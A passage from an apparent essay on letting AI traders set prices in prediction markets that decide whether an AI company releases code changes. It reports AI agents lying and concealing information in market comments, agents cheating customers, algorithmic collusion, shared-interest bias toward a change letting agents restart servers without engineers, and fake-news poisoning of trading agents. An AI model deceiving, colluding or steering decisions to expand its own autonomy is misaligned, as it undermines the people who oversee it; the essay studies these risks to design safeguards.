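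Settling some contracts on the actual result would help where that result eventually becomes known. If the company did this for a random 5% of contracts at the usual rate, the first trader would still expect to gain $2.88 from the false price. Multiplying the payouts on those contracts by 20 would turn the gain into an average loss of $2.71. If a harm took ten years to appear, traders holding those contracts would wait ten years for their money, but the other 95% of contracts could be paid immediately. No such check is possible for a catastrophe that leaves nobody to collect, so traders would have only each other's forecasts to go by.

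## Do AI traders make prices more accurate?

The AI company would open 400 markets a day, and a trader who correctly raises a price from 94 to 98 cents earns about $2. No engineer would work for that, so most of the traders would have to be AI programs. Whether they make prices more accurate depends on three abilities, and a model can be good at one and bad at another. They have to forecast well. They also have to trade profitably, because a trader who keeps losing runs out of money and stops influencing the price. Finally, they have to infer what other traders know from their trades, or the market can't combine different traders' knowledge.

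### Forecasts that match the experts

ForecastBench is an ongoing test in which AI systems and people give probabilities for future events. Half the questions come from forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Manifold, and the other half are about published data such as share prices. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically tied with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The best system, from Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. On the questions from forecasting sites, it ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no model had done before.

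The superforecasters made their forecasts only once, in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the comparison therefore sets AI systems that keep improving against human forecasts that haven't been updated. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' work, but the Forecasting Research Institute accepts that its comparison grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

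A more recent contest on Metaculus doesn't have this problem. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten of the site's professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points a question in summer 2026. A difference that small could easily be luck. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so adding many weak forecasters to a few good ones made the combined forecast much worse. A market should handle weak forecasters better than a team does, but only after they have lost so much money that their trades have little effect on the price.

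A decision market needs conditional forecasts, which may be harder for AI than ordinary ones. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier and found them significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The systems did not seem to fully understand what a condition was. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on such questions, but a new test was months away.

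AI forecasters might help more with causal effects. Ten yes-or-no confounders would require 1,024 sets of markets, which is impractical, but a program can easily answer 1,024 questions. At least one company does something similar, although Alexander knows of no study of how well it works. The forecasts are also hard to score, because only one of the 1,024 combinations actually occurs. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. A software company could do the same with a copy of its system and recorded traffic, at least for failures that show up in a copy.

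Forecasts may be less accurate on questions about AI itself. Alexander says top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, though some experts dispute that this is a special problem. In the summer of 2026, these forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous open questions in mathematics, within the year. That November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems. A company that asked its market about releasing a much more capable model would be asking this kind of question.

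### What AI forecasts add to the price

ForecastBench gives participants the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, so a program could do fairly well by repeating it. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) recalculated the results of 527 forecasters and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the due date. That is a demanding standard, because participants were given an older price. But 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard did no better than a forecaster who copied even that older price.

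Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close to demonstrably beating the market. Dominus measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the result, so lower is better. On the 57 questions with known results, the superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market 0.100. The difference looks real in a test of the superforecasters alone, but it is too small to prove they beat the market after a search through 527 forecasters for one that did.

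The Forecasting Research Institute also ran its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the market price. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, the models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. Nearly all of the models' accuracy on these questions therefore came from the market, and their adjustments to the price made it slightly less accurate, though they had fewer tools than the leading systems. A preprint from June, *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), reached a similar conclusion from 25 rounds of ForecastBench and found that larger models did no better.

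This matters a lot for the AI company because it sets the opening price in its markets. An AI trader that repeats the price on Polymarket is repeating the judgement of thousands of people, but in a new market on retry code it is only repeating the company's opening figure of 94 cents. Two hundred such traders add no more information than one. They would also leave a supplier's false price in place, as the traders who copied the price did in Rasooly and Rozzi's simulation.

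### Why a good forecaster can lose money

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi between 12 January and 9 March 2026. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each could search the web, keep notes and trade every 15 to 45 minutes, and nobody overruled its trades. All six lost between 16% and 31% of their starting money. One of xAI's Grok models was up 15.5% in early February but finished down 20%. Models that did more research did no better.

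The same models lost only about 1% on average in four weeks on Polymarket, where they could look for markets themselves. They also traded much less there. One never placed a bet, and the Grok model that had done well in February placed 18. Zhang and colleagues could not tell how much of the difference in returns came from choosing better markets and how much from more favourable prices.

Other tests had similar results. Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026) describes an exercise in which models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic lost money betting on a simulated Premier League season. *Beyond Forecasting* by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) summarises two more tests. In Prophet Arena, which uses live prediction markets, leading models gave probabilities about as good as the market's but did not break even. In *PolyBench* by Cheng, Liu and Long (2026), most models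 lost money under realistic trading conditions.

A trader profits only if their estimates beat the price by enough to cover the cost of trading. Suppose a contract costs 80 cents and the true chance is 80%. A forecaster whose estimates are always ten points too high or too low still gets a good average Brier score of 0.17, compared with 0.16 for the market and 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. But this forecaster is wrong every time they disagree with the price. When they estimate 90%, they buy and expect to gain ten cents, but on average they only break even before trading costs.

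Kalshi also charges a fee on immediate trades, which *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) gives as 7% × price × (1 − price), with the price in dollars. If the lowest offer is 81 cents, the fee is about 1.1 cents, so the forecaster pays about 82.1 cents for a contract worth 80. An AI trader that repeats this mistake every half hour can lose a large part of its money even if none of its forecasts is terrible.

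Choosing winners is also different from finding good prices. A trader who buys contracts at 90 cents loses an average of five cents a contract if 85% of them pay out $1. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Jang and colleagues in which training a model to predict more outcomes correctly made its trading worse, and the most accurate version lost 14.8%.

The size of the bets matters too. Wang and colleagues applied different betting rules to archived forecasts from their own Polymarket trading program. Betting $10 whenever the forecast implied a gain lost 10.7% of the money staked. Betting more when the expected gain was larger lost 55.5%, because the forecasts tended to be wrong when they differed most from the market. Their full rule, which skipped doubtful trades, limited the total at risk and adjusted the size of each bet, gained 15.9%.

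That gain is weak evidence that the rule would make money again. It came from 42 trades, some of which had not yet settled. The forecasts in the archive had a Brier score of 0.329, which is worse than answering 50% every time. The experiment does show how much the betting rule can change the profit or loss from the same forecasts.

On an exchange, a trader may lose money because of fees. The AI company's own market has no fees, so under Hanson's scoring rule a trade loses money on average exactly when it makes the forecast worse. Suppose the approve price is 94 cents, the true chance of a good week is 96%, and an AI trader puts it at 99%. With the market maker's *b* at $100, if the company approved the change, moving the price to 96 would earn 40 cents on average, while moving it to 99 would lose $2.19. The trader would lose money despite being right that the change would help, because the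 new price is less accurate than the old one.

Today's systems may trade better than these results suggest. Developers have replaced all six models from Prediction Arena's main test, and AI forecasting improved a lot during the year. Zhang and colleagues tested four newer models in March, but with simulated money and for only three days. On Polymarket, the models' returns ranged from a loss of 10% to a gain of 6%, which could be chance. AI may also help professional investors. Sheng and colleagues found that hedge funds using generative AI earned 2% to 4% a year more than those that didn't, after adjusting for risk, although people still ran those funds.

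### Working out what other traders know

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested whether AI traders can learn from each other's trades. Three traders, each with £1,000, took turns to trade on whether an imaginary company's profits would exceed a million. The answer depended on three yes-or-no facts, such as whether sales in one country would pass a million, and each fact was equally likely to be true or false. Each trader saw one or two of them. Together, the traders always had enough information to work out the answer, and they all knew the rules, so if they reasoned perfectly, the price would end at $1 or zero.

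In the easiest setting, the contract pays $1 if at least two of three facts are true, and all three are. The first trader sees that the first fact is true. There is a 75% chance that at least one of the others is also true, so the trader moves the price to 75 cents. The price would have gone to 25 cents if the first fact were false, so the second trader can tell that it is true. The second trader also sees that the second fact is true and moves the price to $1.

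In the hardest setting, the contract pays if exactly two facts are true. All three are true, so it pays nothing. Each trader sees the two facts that the others are missing:

- The first trader sees that the second and third facts are true. The contract pays only if the first is false, so the trader sets the price at 50 cents. This tells the others that the second and third facts are not both false, because the price would then have been zero.
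- The second trader sees that the first and third facts are true and also leaves the price at 50. If the third fact had been false, this trader would have known that the second was true, and would have moved the price to zero or $1. Leaving the price alone therefore reveals that the third fact is true.
- The third trader sees that the first two facts are true, works out from the unchanged price that the third is too, and sells until the price is zero.

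The third trader has to learn something from a price that didn't move, which is a version of a well-known puzzle about people who can see everyone's hat except their own. The models could describe the puzzle fairly accurately in a separate conversation, but none seems to have recognised it in the market.

In January 2026, Galanis ran 1,772 markets with eight models, mostly small ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. The models traded in twelve teams of three, some with identical models and some mixed. In April, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

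| Setting | Contract pays if | Median probability on the right answer, January | Ended near the right answer, four strongest January teams | Ended near the right answer, April models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two facts are true (all three are) | Almost 100% | 66% | 81% |
| Medium | All three are true (one is false) | Almost 100% | 87% | 100% |
| Hard | All three are true (they are) | 73% | 44% | 51% |
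| Very hard | Exactly two are true (all three are) | 50% | 22% | 17% |

*Results from Galanis. "Near" means within ten cents.*

People have much the same limit, as most subjects in comparable experiments manage no more than two steps of reasoning about what others know. The newer models did better in the first three settings but still failed in the hardest, though in a different way. The share of markets that ended close to the wrong answer fell from 30% for all the January teams to 10%, while the share that ended near 50 cents rose from 38% to 66%. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 have all appeared since, and the September version of Galanis's paper doesn't include them.

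A price of 50 cents is useless to somebody who wants a forecast, but the AI company is much safer with uncertain traders than with confidently wrong ones. If AI traders can't work out whether a change helps and leave both prices near 94 cents, the gap stays below two cents and the company holds the change back. That delays some good changes, but a confidently wrong price could release a harmful one.

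The hardest setting is somewhat realistic, because an unchanged price is often informative. If the engineer who knows the retry code best has watched the market for an hour without selling, that is a reason to think the change is safe. In this experiment, AI traders usually missed such clues.

### Talking, deceiving and the starting price

Prices didn't become more accurate when traders could post public comments, when markets ran longer, or when traders were told to think about their profits over all rounds instead of just the current one. Economic theory predicts this for perfectly rational traders, but these traders clearly weren't perfectly rational. Galanis therefore compared their public comments with the private notes that only they could see later.

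The private notes averaged about 84 words and the public comments 40. Gemini 3 Flash, the most capable of the eight models that had traded in January, judged whether each comment revealed the trader's fact, held it back or lied about it. Markets could last three, six or nine rounds, and traders were more open in rounds three, six and nine. This was true even in rounds three and six of nine-round markets, when six or three rounds remained. The first two traders were barely more open on their own last turns, when telling the truth could no longer hurt them. The traders seem to have learned that people hide information until the end of a game without working out when their own game ended.

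In a further 1,728 markets, Galanis told the traders what the first round of experiments had found, including that comments had no effect on accuracy. Prices didn't improve, but the traders concealed and lied more. A company that shares such results with its AI traders may therefore get less honest comments and no better prices.

Markets started at 30, 50 or 70 cents, and on average the starting price did not affect the final price. That is more encouraging than the results from ForecastBench, where models relied heavily on the price. A likely reason is that these traders had decisive private information and knew that the starting price meant nothing. In the hardest setting, the worst errors were larger in markets that started closer to the truth, although the typical market was unaffected. Galanis has no clear explanation for this, and the effect on average error was only marginally significant.

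The median market improved with trading, but the average score got worse. Each trader lost £46 on average, and under the scoring rule, traders lose money as a group only if the final price scores worse than the starting one. The average got worse because a minority of markets became almost certain of the wrong answer, which happened less often with more capable teams. The company could avoid some of the damage by limiting how far any one AI trader can move a price.

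### Who profits, and who leaves

Gomez-Cram and colleagues counted 3% of Polymarket accounts as skilled winners, and those accounts took a large share of the gains. According to Galanis, Bossaerts and colleagues also found that informed traders were a small minority in real markets that used Hanson's scoring rule, and that markets with informed traders forecast better than those without. A market could therefore become much less accurate after losing a few informed traders, but stay as accurate after losing most of its other users.

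Polymarket's pseudonymous accounts don't show whether a person or a program is betting, so programs are hard to count. Some of the trading is surely automated, because simple contradictions between basketball prices disappeared within seconds. But a program can look for contradictions without predicting who will win, so even an exact figure for automated trading wouldn't show how much of it came from AI forecasters. Trading by AI forecasters is likely to grow, since Robinhood, a large US trading app, announced in May 2026 that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts.

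Whether people keep trading depends on what they can still earn. In Galanis's experiment, traders earned about £14 more for each extra point they scored on an index of general ability, and about £11 less for each extra point in their team's average. If both of a trader's opponents became ten points more capable, the trader would earn about £73 less. The traders were all AIs, but people who compete with better AI traders should also expect to earn less.

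The AI company's engineers might stop trading if AI traders reduce their profits, even though the engineers know things that the programs don't. For the payment system, the stakes could justify a *b* of $22,000. Suppose the approve and hold markets both open at 94 cents, and public test results suggest that the change raises the chance of a good week to 95%. An engineer who spends an hour talking to the team that made the change learns that it also fixes an old fault nobody wrote down, and puts the chance at 98%. Without AI traders, the engineer moves the approve price from 94 to 98 cents and expects to earn about $415 if the company approves the change. If AI traders have already moved the price to 95 cents, the engineer expects to earn about $267.

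Suppose only one such conversation in three turns up anything useful. An hour's work then earns the engineer $138 on average without AI traders and $89 with them. If the engineer's time is worth $100 an hour, the engineer stops asking when AI traders are present. The approve price stays at 95 cents, only one cent above the hold price, so the company holds back a useful change. AI traders have made the price more accurate than the company's opening figure, but less accurate than the engineer would have made it.

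Stock markets offer some evidence for this. Galanis cites Weller's finding that algorithmic trading can reduce the effort people put into finding new information, so that prices reflect less about companies' real value. Prices already miss much of what traders know privately. Page and Siemroth analysed 664 laboratory markets and found that prices reflected almost all public information but less than half of private information.

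Other studies of stock markets found that algorithms made shares easier to trade and helped prices adjust to news. The AI company already pays an automated market maker to quote prices, so it would gain less from extra liquidity than from constant attention. Without AI traders, some of its one-hour markets might close before any informed trader had looked at them. AI traders could check the markets every minute, and could afford to study a change for a reward of $1.89.

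AI traders are therefore clearly worth using for the 200 routine changes a day. No engineer would have traded for $1.89, so AI traders drive nobody away, and even a modest improvement on the opening price is a gain. On the payment system, AI traders could drive away engineers who know something useful. To avoid this, the company could pay engineers directly for what they know, or let them trade before the AI traders do, so that they earn the full $415.

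Letting engineers trade first works only if the AI traders understand what the engineer's trade means. A program that sees only the public tests would think 98 cents too high and sell until the price was back at 95. It would lose $267 on average if the company approved the change anyway, and the company would probably hold the change instead. Working out what the trade means is no harder than the inference in Galanis's easiest setting, which the newer models usually got right. But Galanis's traders knew that everyone else had true information and wanted only to profit from it. If AI traders treat every early purchase as a sign of hidden knowledge, a supplier can raise the price with a small bid and they will keep it there.

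## What happens when AI traders have a stake in the decision?

A supplier who wants a change approved has to mislead the AI traders or outspend them, but the AI traders can also distort a price without any help. Suppose the company's agents all run on one developer's language model, and one of them proposes a change that would let the agents restart servers without asking an engineer. Most of the traders betting on that change run on the same model. The argument against trusting their price has four premises:

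1. AI traders supply most of the money and skill in the market.
2. Many of them share a model, a developer or an aim with the system that proposed the change.
3. What they share leads them to push the approve price too high or the hold price too low.
4. Nobody else can spot the error, or afford to correct it.

If all four are true, the company will approve what these traders favour, whether or not it is safe.

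AI traders would almost certainly dominate the markets on routine changes, where a correct trade earns about $2, but engineers could earn enough to take part in the payment system's markets. Many traders would also share a model with the agent that wrote the change, because only a few developers make the strongest models. It is less clear that sharing a model would bias the price, and if it did, someone might correct the bias.

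### How alike the models' mistakes are

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 settled questions from Metaculus. The models come from three rival companies, yet their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the errors rise and fall together perfectly. Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

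The figure of 0.77 overstates how alike the models' mistakes are. Spiro measures an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so every forecaster's error includes the luck in the outcome. Two people who correctly give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads have perfectly correlated errors by this measure, though neither has made a mistake. The combined forecast of Metaculus users had an average squared error of 0.084, and the models' was about 0.175. If luck accounted for all of the 0.084, the correlation between the models' real mistakes would be about 0.5. The true figure is probably between 0.5 and 0.77.

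Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by using questions with a known right answer. They compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. People would probably also agree more than 33% of the time, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But more accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different developers. Today's models are much more accurate than those in either study, so buying models from several developers may add less variety than it seems to.

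In a second experiment by Kim and colleagues, when one model graded the others' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. It especially overrated models from its own developer. A trader that runs on the same model as the agent may likewise overlook a bug for the same reason that the agent wrote it.

An error that AI traders share can change the company's decision only if it differs between the two markets. Spiro's three models overestimated the chance of an event by 7 to 14 points on average. If AI traders overestimated the chance of a good week by the same amount in both markets, the gap between the prices would still be correct, even though both prices would be too high.

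Traders can also share an error because they have all read the same false report. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a program wrote fake financial news and refined it based on how trading agents reacted. About 69% of the fake items reached the agents' decisions, and 27% changed a trade. One faulty test report could mislead all the company's AI traders at once, even if different developers made them.

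### Ten traders who think alike

Suppose *n* AI traders with equal amounts of money each estimate how much a change affects the chance of a good week. Let σ be the standard deviation of each estimate's error, which is roughly its typical size, and let ρ be the correlation between any two traders' errors. If the price settles at their average estimate, the variance of its error, which is the standard deviation squared, is

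σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ) ÷ *n*

When the errors are independent, ρ is zero and the variance is σ² ÷ *n*, so the average of ten traders' errors is typically about a third as large as one trader's error. When the traders make identical errors, ρ is one and the variance is σ², so ten traders are no better than one. Copies of one model differ a little because their answers are partly random, but averaging removes only that random part.

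Suppose σ is three points, and each of the day's 200 changes would lower the chance of a good week from 94% to 93%. The hold price is correct at 94 cents. The company releases a change if the approve price reaches 96 cents, so it releases one of these only if the traders' average is at least three points too high. If the errors follow a bell curve, the results are as follows.

| Ten traders | Correlation (ρ) | Typical error of the average | Harmful changes released |
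|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0 | 0.9 points | One every six days |
| As alike as human forecasters | 0.2 | 1.6 points | 6 a day |
| Rival developers' models, lower estimate | 0.5 | 2.2 points | 18 a day |
| Rival developers' models, higher estimate | 0.77 | 2.7 points | 26 a day |
| Copies of one model | 1 | 3.0 points | 32 a day |

Adding more traders barely helps once their errors are correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, the typical error of the average cannot fall below 2.1 points, even with a million traders. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns more generally that a market design that works with random traders may not work with correlated ones.

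The figures in the table are for traders who are as likely to underrate a change as to overrate it. If the traders also share a one-point bias towards approval, averaging cannot remove it. Ten independent traders would then let through three or four harmful changes a day, and ten copies of one trader would let through about 50.

### Three causes of the same price

An approve price that is three points too high may come from a shared mistake, a shared interest or coordination. The company would see the same price in each case, but the remedies differ.

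| Cause | What the traders believe | What happens to their money | How the company could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mistake | The change is good | They lose it | See whether they make the same error on changes that don't affect them |
| Shared interest | The change is bad, but they want it approved | They lose in the market and gain outside it | See whether the error appears only on changes that benefit them |
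| Coordination | The price is wrong, but correcting it would cost them more than it earns | They gain as a group | Make one trader correct the price in a copy of the market and watch the others |

The evidence is strongest for shared mistakes. The evidence for shared interest is indirect, because none of the experiments described here gave AI traders a stake in a decision determined by their own prices. A program trained only to make trading profits gains nothing when the company adopts another copy of its model, but its owner may. A developer that sells the model and also runs trading accounts is in the same position as the supplier with $10,000 at stake, except that it can set up as many skilled traders as it likes.

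AI agents do act on private interests in other markets. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026), GPT-5.1 agents played experts who diagnose a customer's problem and then choose the treatment and the price. Experts with no special instructions tried to cheat customers when they could, by charging for work they hadn't done or choosing a cheap treatment that didn't work. Experts told to care about fairness or about everyone's total earnings almost never cheated. The customers, also GPT-5.1, focused on low prices and ignored what the experts stood to gain. AI traders with the same habit would trust a supplier's bid without considering what the supplier stood to gain.

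### Programs that learn to hold back

The best-known evidence of coordination comes from *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), which simulated two trading programs that know an asset's true value. In each period, the programs place orders alongside people who trade for unrelated reasons, and a market maker sets the price based on the total orders. Large buy orders from the programs raise the price they pay, so together they earn the most when both keep their orders small. Either could earn more for a while by placing larger orders than the other. The programs learned by trial and error, without communicating or being told to cooperate, and both settled on small orders.

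How the programs reached this outcome depended on how much random trading there was. With little of it, both programs learned to trade aggressively for about two periods after any large price movement. This threat made it worthwhile to hold back, and profits were about 10% above the competitive level. When Dou and colleagues hid past prices from the programs, the extra profit disappeared. With a lot of random trading, neither program retaliated against the other. Aggressive orders sometimes lost heavily through bad luck, and the program then stopped placing them, so it never learned that they were usually profitable. In both cases, the programs responded too little to their information, and prices became less informative.

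Brown (2025) objects in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that collusion requires an agreement or an intention. That may matter to a court, but a company that relies on the price is worse off whether or not the traders' behavior counts as collusion.

Language models seem less likely to punish each other. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to compete harder for one period, and compared its rival's behavior in the two markets. None of the language models that traded without special training or instructions punished the other trader. In a separate game where agents set prices, GPT-5.2 matched a rival's 10% price cut in full, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions.

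Training can change this by accident. Tran and Yu trained small models to make money against a rival that kept undercutting them, and the models learned to match its cuts. When copies of such a model then played each other, most kept prices at about twice cost, although nobody had trained them to collude. In four of nine training runs, a copy that cut its price by 10% lost money because the other copy matched the cut.

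A wrong price alone is not enough to show that traders coordinated. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated a classic experiment in which buyers and sellers who know only their own price limits should settle on a price of $2. After five rounds, people's prices in the original experiment were about 3.5% away from $2, while GPT-5.4's were about 16% away and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 28%. GPT-5.4 agents kept improving their offers by one cent at a time and often ran out of time to trade. Their prices could look like collusion to an investigator who assumed that honest traders would have reached $2.

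The company's own market gives traders little reason to hold back as Dou's programs did. Hanson's market maker pays traders as a group for how much more accurate the final price is than the opening price. If the market settles, ten traders who shared their profits would expect to earn the most by moving the price all the way to their honest estimate.

But they could still gain by changing which market settles. In the earlier example with true chances of 70% and 80%, getting the change approved earned a trader $5.83, while restoring the hold price earned 31 cents. Now suppose ten traders split the $5.83 equally by buying approve contracts, so each expects 58 cents if the company approves the change and nothing if it holds it. A trader who restored the hold price would earn 31 cents but lose the 58, so all ten leave the false price alone. They need no agreement or threat, because they all gain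 from approval. Somebody who owns no approve contracts can still profit by correcting the price. The lottery designed by Chen, Kash and colleagues would also remove the conflict.

### Would rivals correct the price?

Supporters of markets can answer that other traders can profit by correcting a biased group. Suppose copies of one model push the approve price from 94 to 97 cents for a change that would lower the chance of a good week to 93%. If the company approves the change and *b* is $100, the copies lose $1.93 on average, and another developer's model that moved the price back to 93 cents would gain $2.01 on average. If the copies keep making the same mistake, they keep losing money until they can no longer affect the price.

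The rival can block a change even if it partly shares the copies' error. If the copies overrate a change by three points and the correlation is 0.5, a rival that is equally accurate overall will overrate it by 1.5 points on average. It will put the chance of a good week at about 94.5%, below the 96 cents needed for approval. Even with a correlation of 0.77, its estimate will average only about 95.3%. One differently trained model with enough money could block many of the changes in the table. It might have its own reason to block a competitor's changes, but holding back a good change usually does the company less harm than releasing a bad one.

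Refunds weaken this answer considerably. If a rival gets the change blocked, the refund leaves the rival with no profit and the copies with no loss, so the copies can try again. If the rival fails, the copies lose money, but only after seven days. At 32 harmful changes a day, the company would release more than 220 before the copies first lost money.

Skilled traders may also prefer to follow a wrong price. In *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026), six language models repeatedly forecast the price of an asset worth 60, and their forecasts determined the price. Gemini 3 Flash always forecast 60 when it played against copies of itself. When it played against five models that followed trends, it began to predict what they would do, followed the trend and earned more than they did. It also made the price swings larger. The models earned money by forecasting the price, so a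 forecast of 60 when the price was 500 would have earned nothing. The AI company's contracts pay on what happens to the live system, so traders have more reason to correct an error than they would in MetaDAO's token-price markets or in markets that settle on the last forecast.

In a presentation for a European Central Bank forum, Goldstein (2026) said that early theoretical work suggests humans may keep an advantage over trading algorithms in many cases. The presentation also describes newer programs that plan ahead and learn to create price bubbles together, then sell at the same time.

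Zero-sum rewards like Hudson's would make traders compete, but two copies of the same trader that make the same mistake both score zero, so the rewards don't penalize the mistake.

Trading also leaves records, and the company can rerun an AI trader, unlike a person. It could have the trader price the same change with the proposing agent's name removed, or force a correction in a copy of the market, as Tran and Yu did. But Ren and colleagues found that none of the studies of AI trading agents they reviewed recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. They consider an agent's own explanation weak evidence, because it may not describe what led to the trade. In one benchmark they cite, the best method identified the agent responsible for a group's failure 53.5% of the time, but the decisive step only 14.2% of the time. The company would have to save each trader's inputs, model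 version and orders from the start. Even with those records, it might see that ten traders had moved a price together but not know why.

### What the safeguards cost in information

Identity checks would let the company see which accounts run on the same model. Without them, ten copies of one model look like ten separate opinions. In Optimism's trial, about nine in ten sign-ups were suspected bots. *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) argues that agreement among copies of one agent should count as a single source. But an engineer who distrusts a colleague's change may not want to bet against it under their own name. An outside body could check identities and tell the company only which accounts run on the same model.

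Position limits should then apply to each group of related accounts. For example, the company could stop any group from widening the gap between the approve and hold prices by more than one point. At least two groups would then have to favour a change before the gap reached two points. Trades that narrow the gap could remain unlimited, since a mistaken one only delays a change. That delay can still be serious for an urgent security fix.

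The limit would discourage some of the best-informed people. In the payment system's market, the engineer who could expect $415 for moving the approve price from 94 to 98 cents would expect only $148 if the limit stopped the move at 95. That is about $49 for each hour spent asking, too little to be worth the engineer's time. The company could allow named engineers a higher limit, but that would make their accounts more valuable to anyone who wanted to influence a decision.

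Barring traders with a stake in the decision would exclude the model that wrote the change, its developer and any supplier who gains from approval, who are also the traders most likely to know how the change works. At a company where one model writes most of the code, that model could rarely trade. The company could let excluded parties submit evidence without betting, but it would have to be careful how it paid them. In a simulation by Chen, Peng and colleagues, paying a monitoring program for every report, instead of for new evidence, filled the record with repetition, and the number of wrongly settled contracts rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per run.

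Requiring a mix of models reduces the correlation between their errors, but may bring in weaker forecasters. If ten copies of a model each have a typical error of three points, their average does too. The average of ten different models with a correlation of 0.5 is just as accurate even if each model has a typical error of four points. At a correlation of 0.77, each model's typical error must be below about 3.4 points. The company could therefore accept models with errors a third larger than the best model's if the 0.5 estimate is right, but only about an eighth larger if the 0.77 estimate is right.

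The kind of difference between AI traders also matters. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested AI sellers in a pricing game. Two identical patient sellers kept prices 22% above the competitive level. The figure fell to 10% when one seller cared only about immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less data about the other's prices. With five sellers, it was 3%. But when a large model was paired with a smaller one, prices stayed 21% above the competitive level, because the large model set a high price and the small one followed. Traders in a one-hour market face different incentives from sellers, so these percentages may not carry over, but they suggest that differences in data and aims reduce collusion more than differences in model size.

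Mixing different models can also make prices less stable. Saxena and colleagues put six different models in one market. Only two of them had produced bubbles when trading with their own copies, but bubbles formed in about half of 50 mixed runs. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) had found in *LLM Trading* that older models priced an asset close to its real value, both with their own copies and in mixed markets. The outcome therefore seems to depend heavily on which models take part.

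The company could choose its mix of models by measuring how much their mistakes overlap. It could ask each model to price old changes whose faults engineers have since found, and give more money to accurate models that catch what the others miss. It would have to repeat the test whenever a developer updated a model.

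## Approval, veto or advice

So far, the AI company's software has released a change whenever the approve price was at least two cents above the hold price. This lets the market approve changes, because the price alone determines whether a change is released. The company could give the market less power. With a veto, another process would propose the release and the price could only block it. With an advisory role, a person or institution would consider the price before deciding.

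In *Futarchy*, a short manifesto, Hanson wants the market to approve policies. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, he also offers two smaller steps. In the first, anybody may open advisory markets on policies, and politicians may read or ignore these markets. In the second, the legislature still writes the laws, but a bill fails if the market's estimate of welfare is clearly lower with the bill than without it.

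The company could copy the veto over bills. Its automated reviewer would work as it does now, and the software would release each change it passes unless the approve price was at least two cents below the hold price.

| Power | What happens if nobody trades | Who gains by moving the price | Which error becomes likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The company holds the change | A supplier who wants the change released | Holding back good changes |
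| Veto | The company releases the change | A rival who wants it blocked, or a supplier who wants to escape a deserved veto | Releasing harmful changes that nobody examined |
| Advice | An engineer decides without help | Anyone who can sway the engineer | Trusting a bad price, or ignoring a good one |

### What a veto does to errors and incentives

Suppose 196 of the day's 200 changes each raise the chance of a good week by half a point, and the other four each lower it by ten. Suppose traders have examined every change, the hold price is correct, and the approve price is typically off by 2.2 points, the lower estimate for ten models from rival developers. If the market must approve each change before release, the company releases only about 49 of the 196 good changes and almost none of the harmful ones. If the market can only veto changes, the company releases about 171 of the good ones,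 and nearly every harmful one is still blocked.

The veto does much better here because most changes are good and the bad ones are very bad. It does worse against small harms. A change that lowers the chance of a good week by three percentage points gets past the veto about a third of the time, but wins approval only about 1% of the time.

These figures also assume that traders have examined the change. If nobody has, both prices stay at 94 cents, and the veto lets the change through. Traders who get a bad change blocked still earn nothing. That does limited damage under a power of approval, because unexamined changes stay out anyway. Under a veto, the company relies on these traders to find flaws, so it would need to pay a separate bounty for them.

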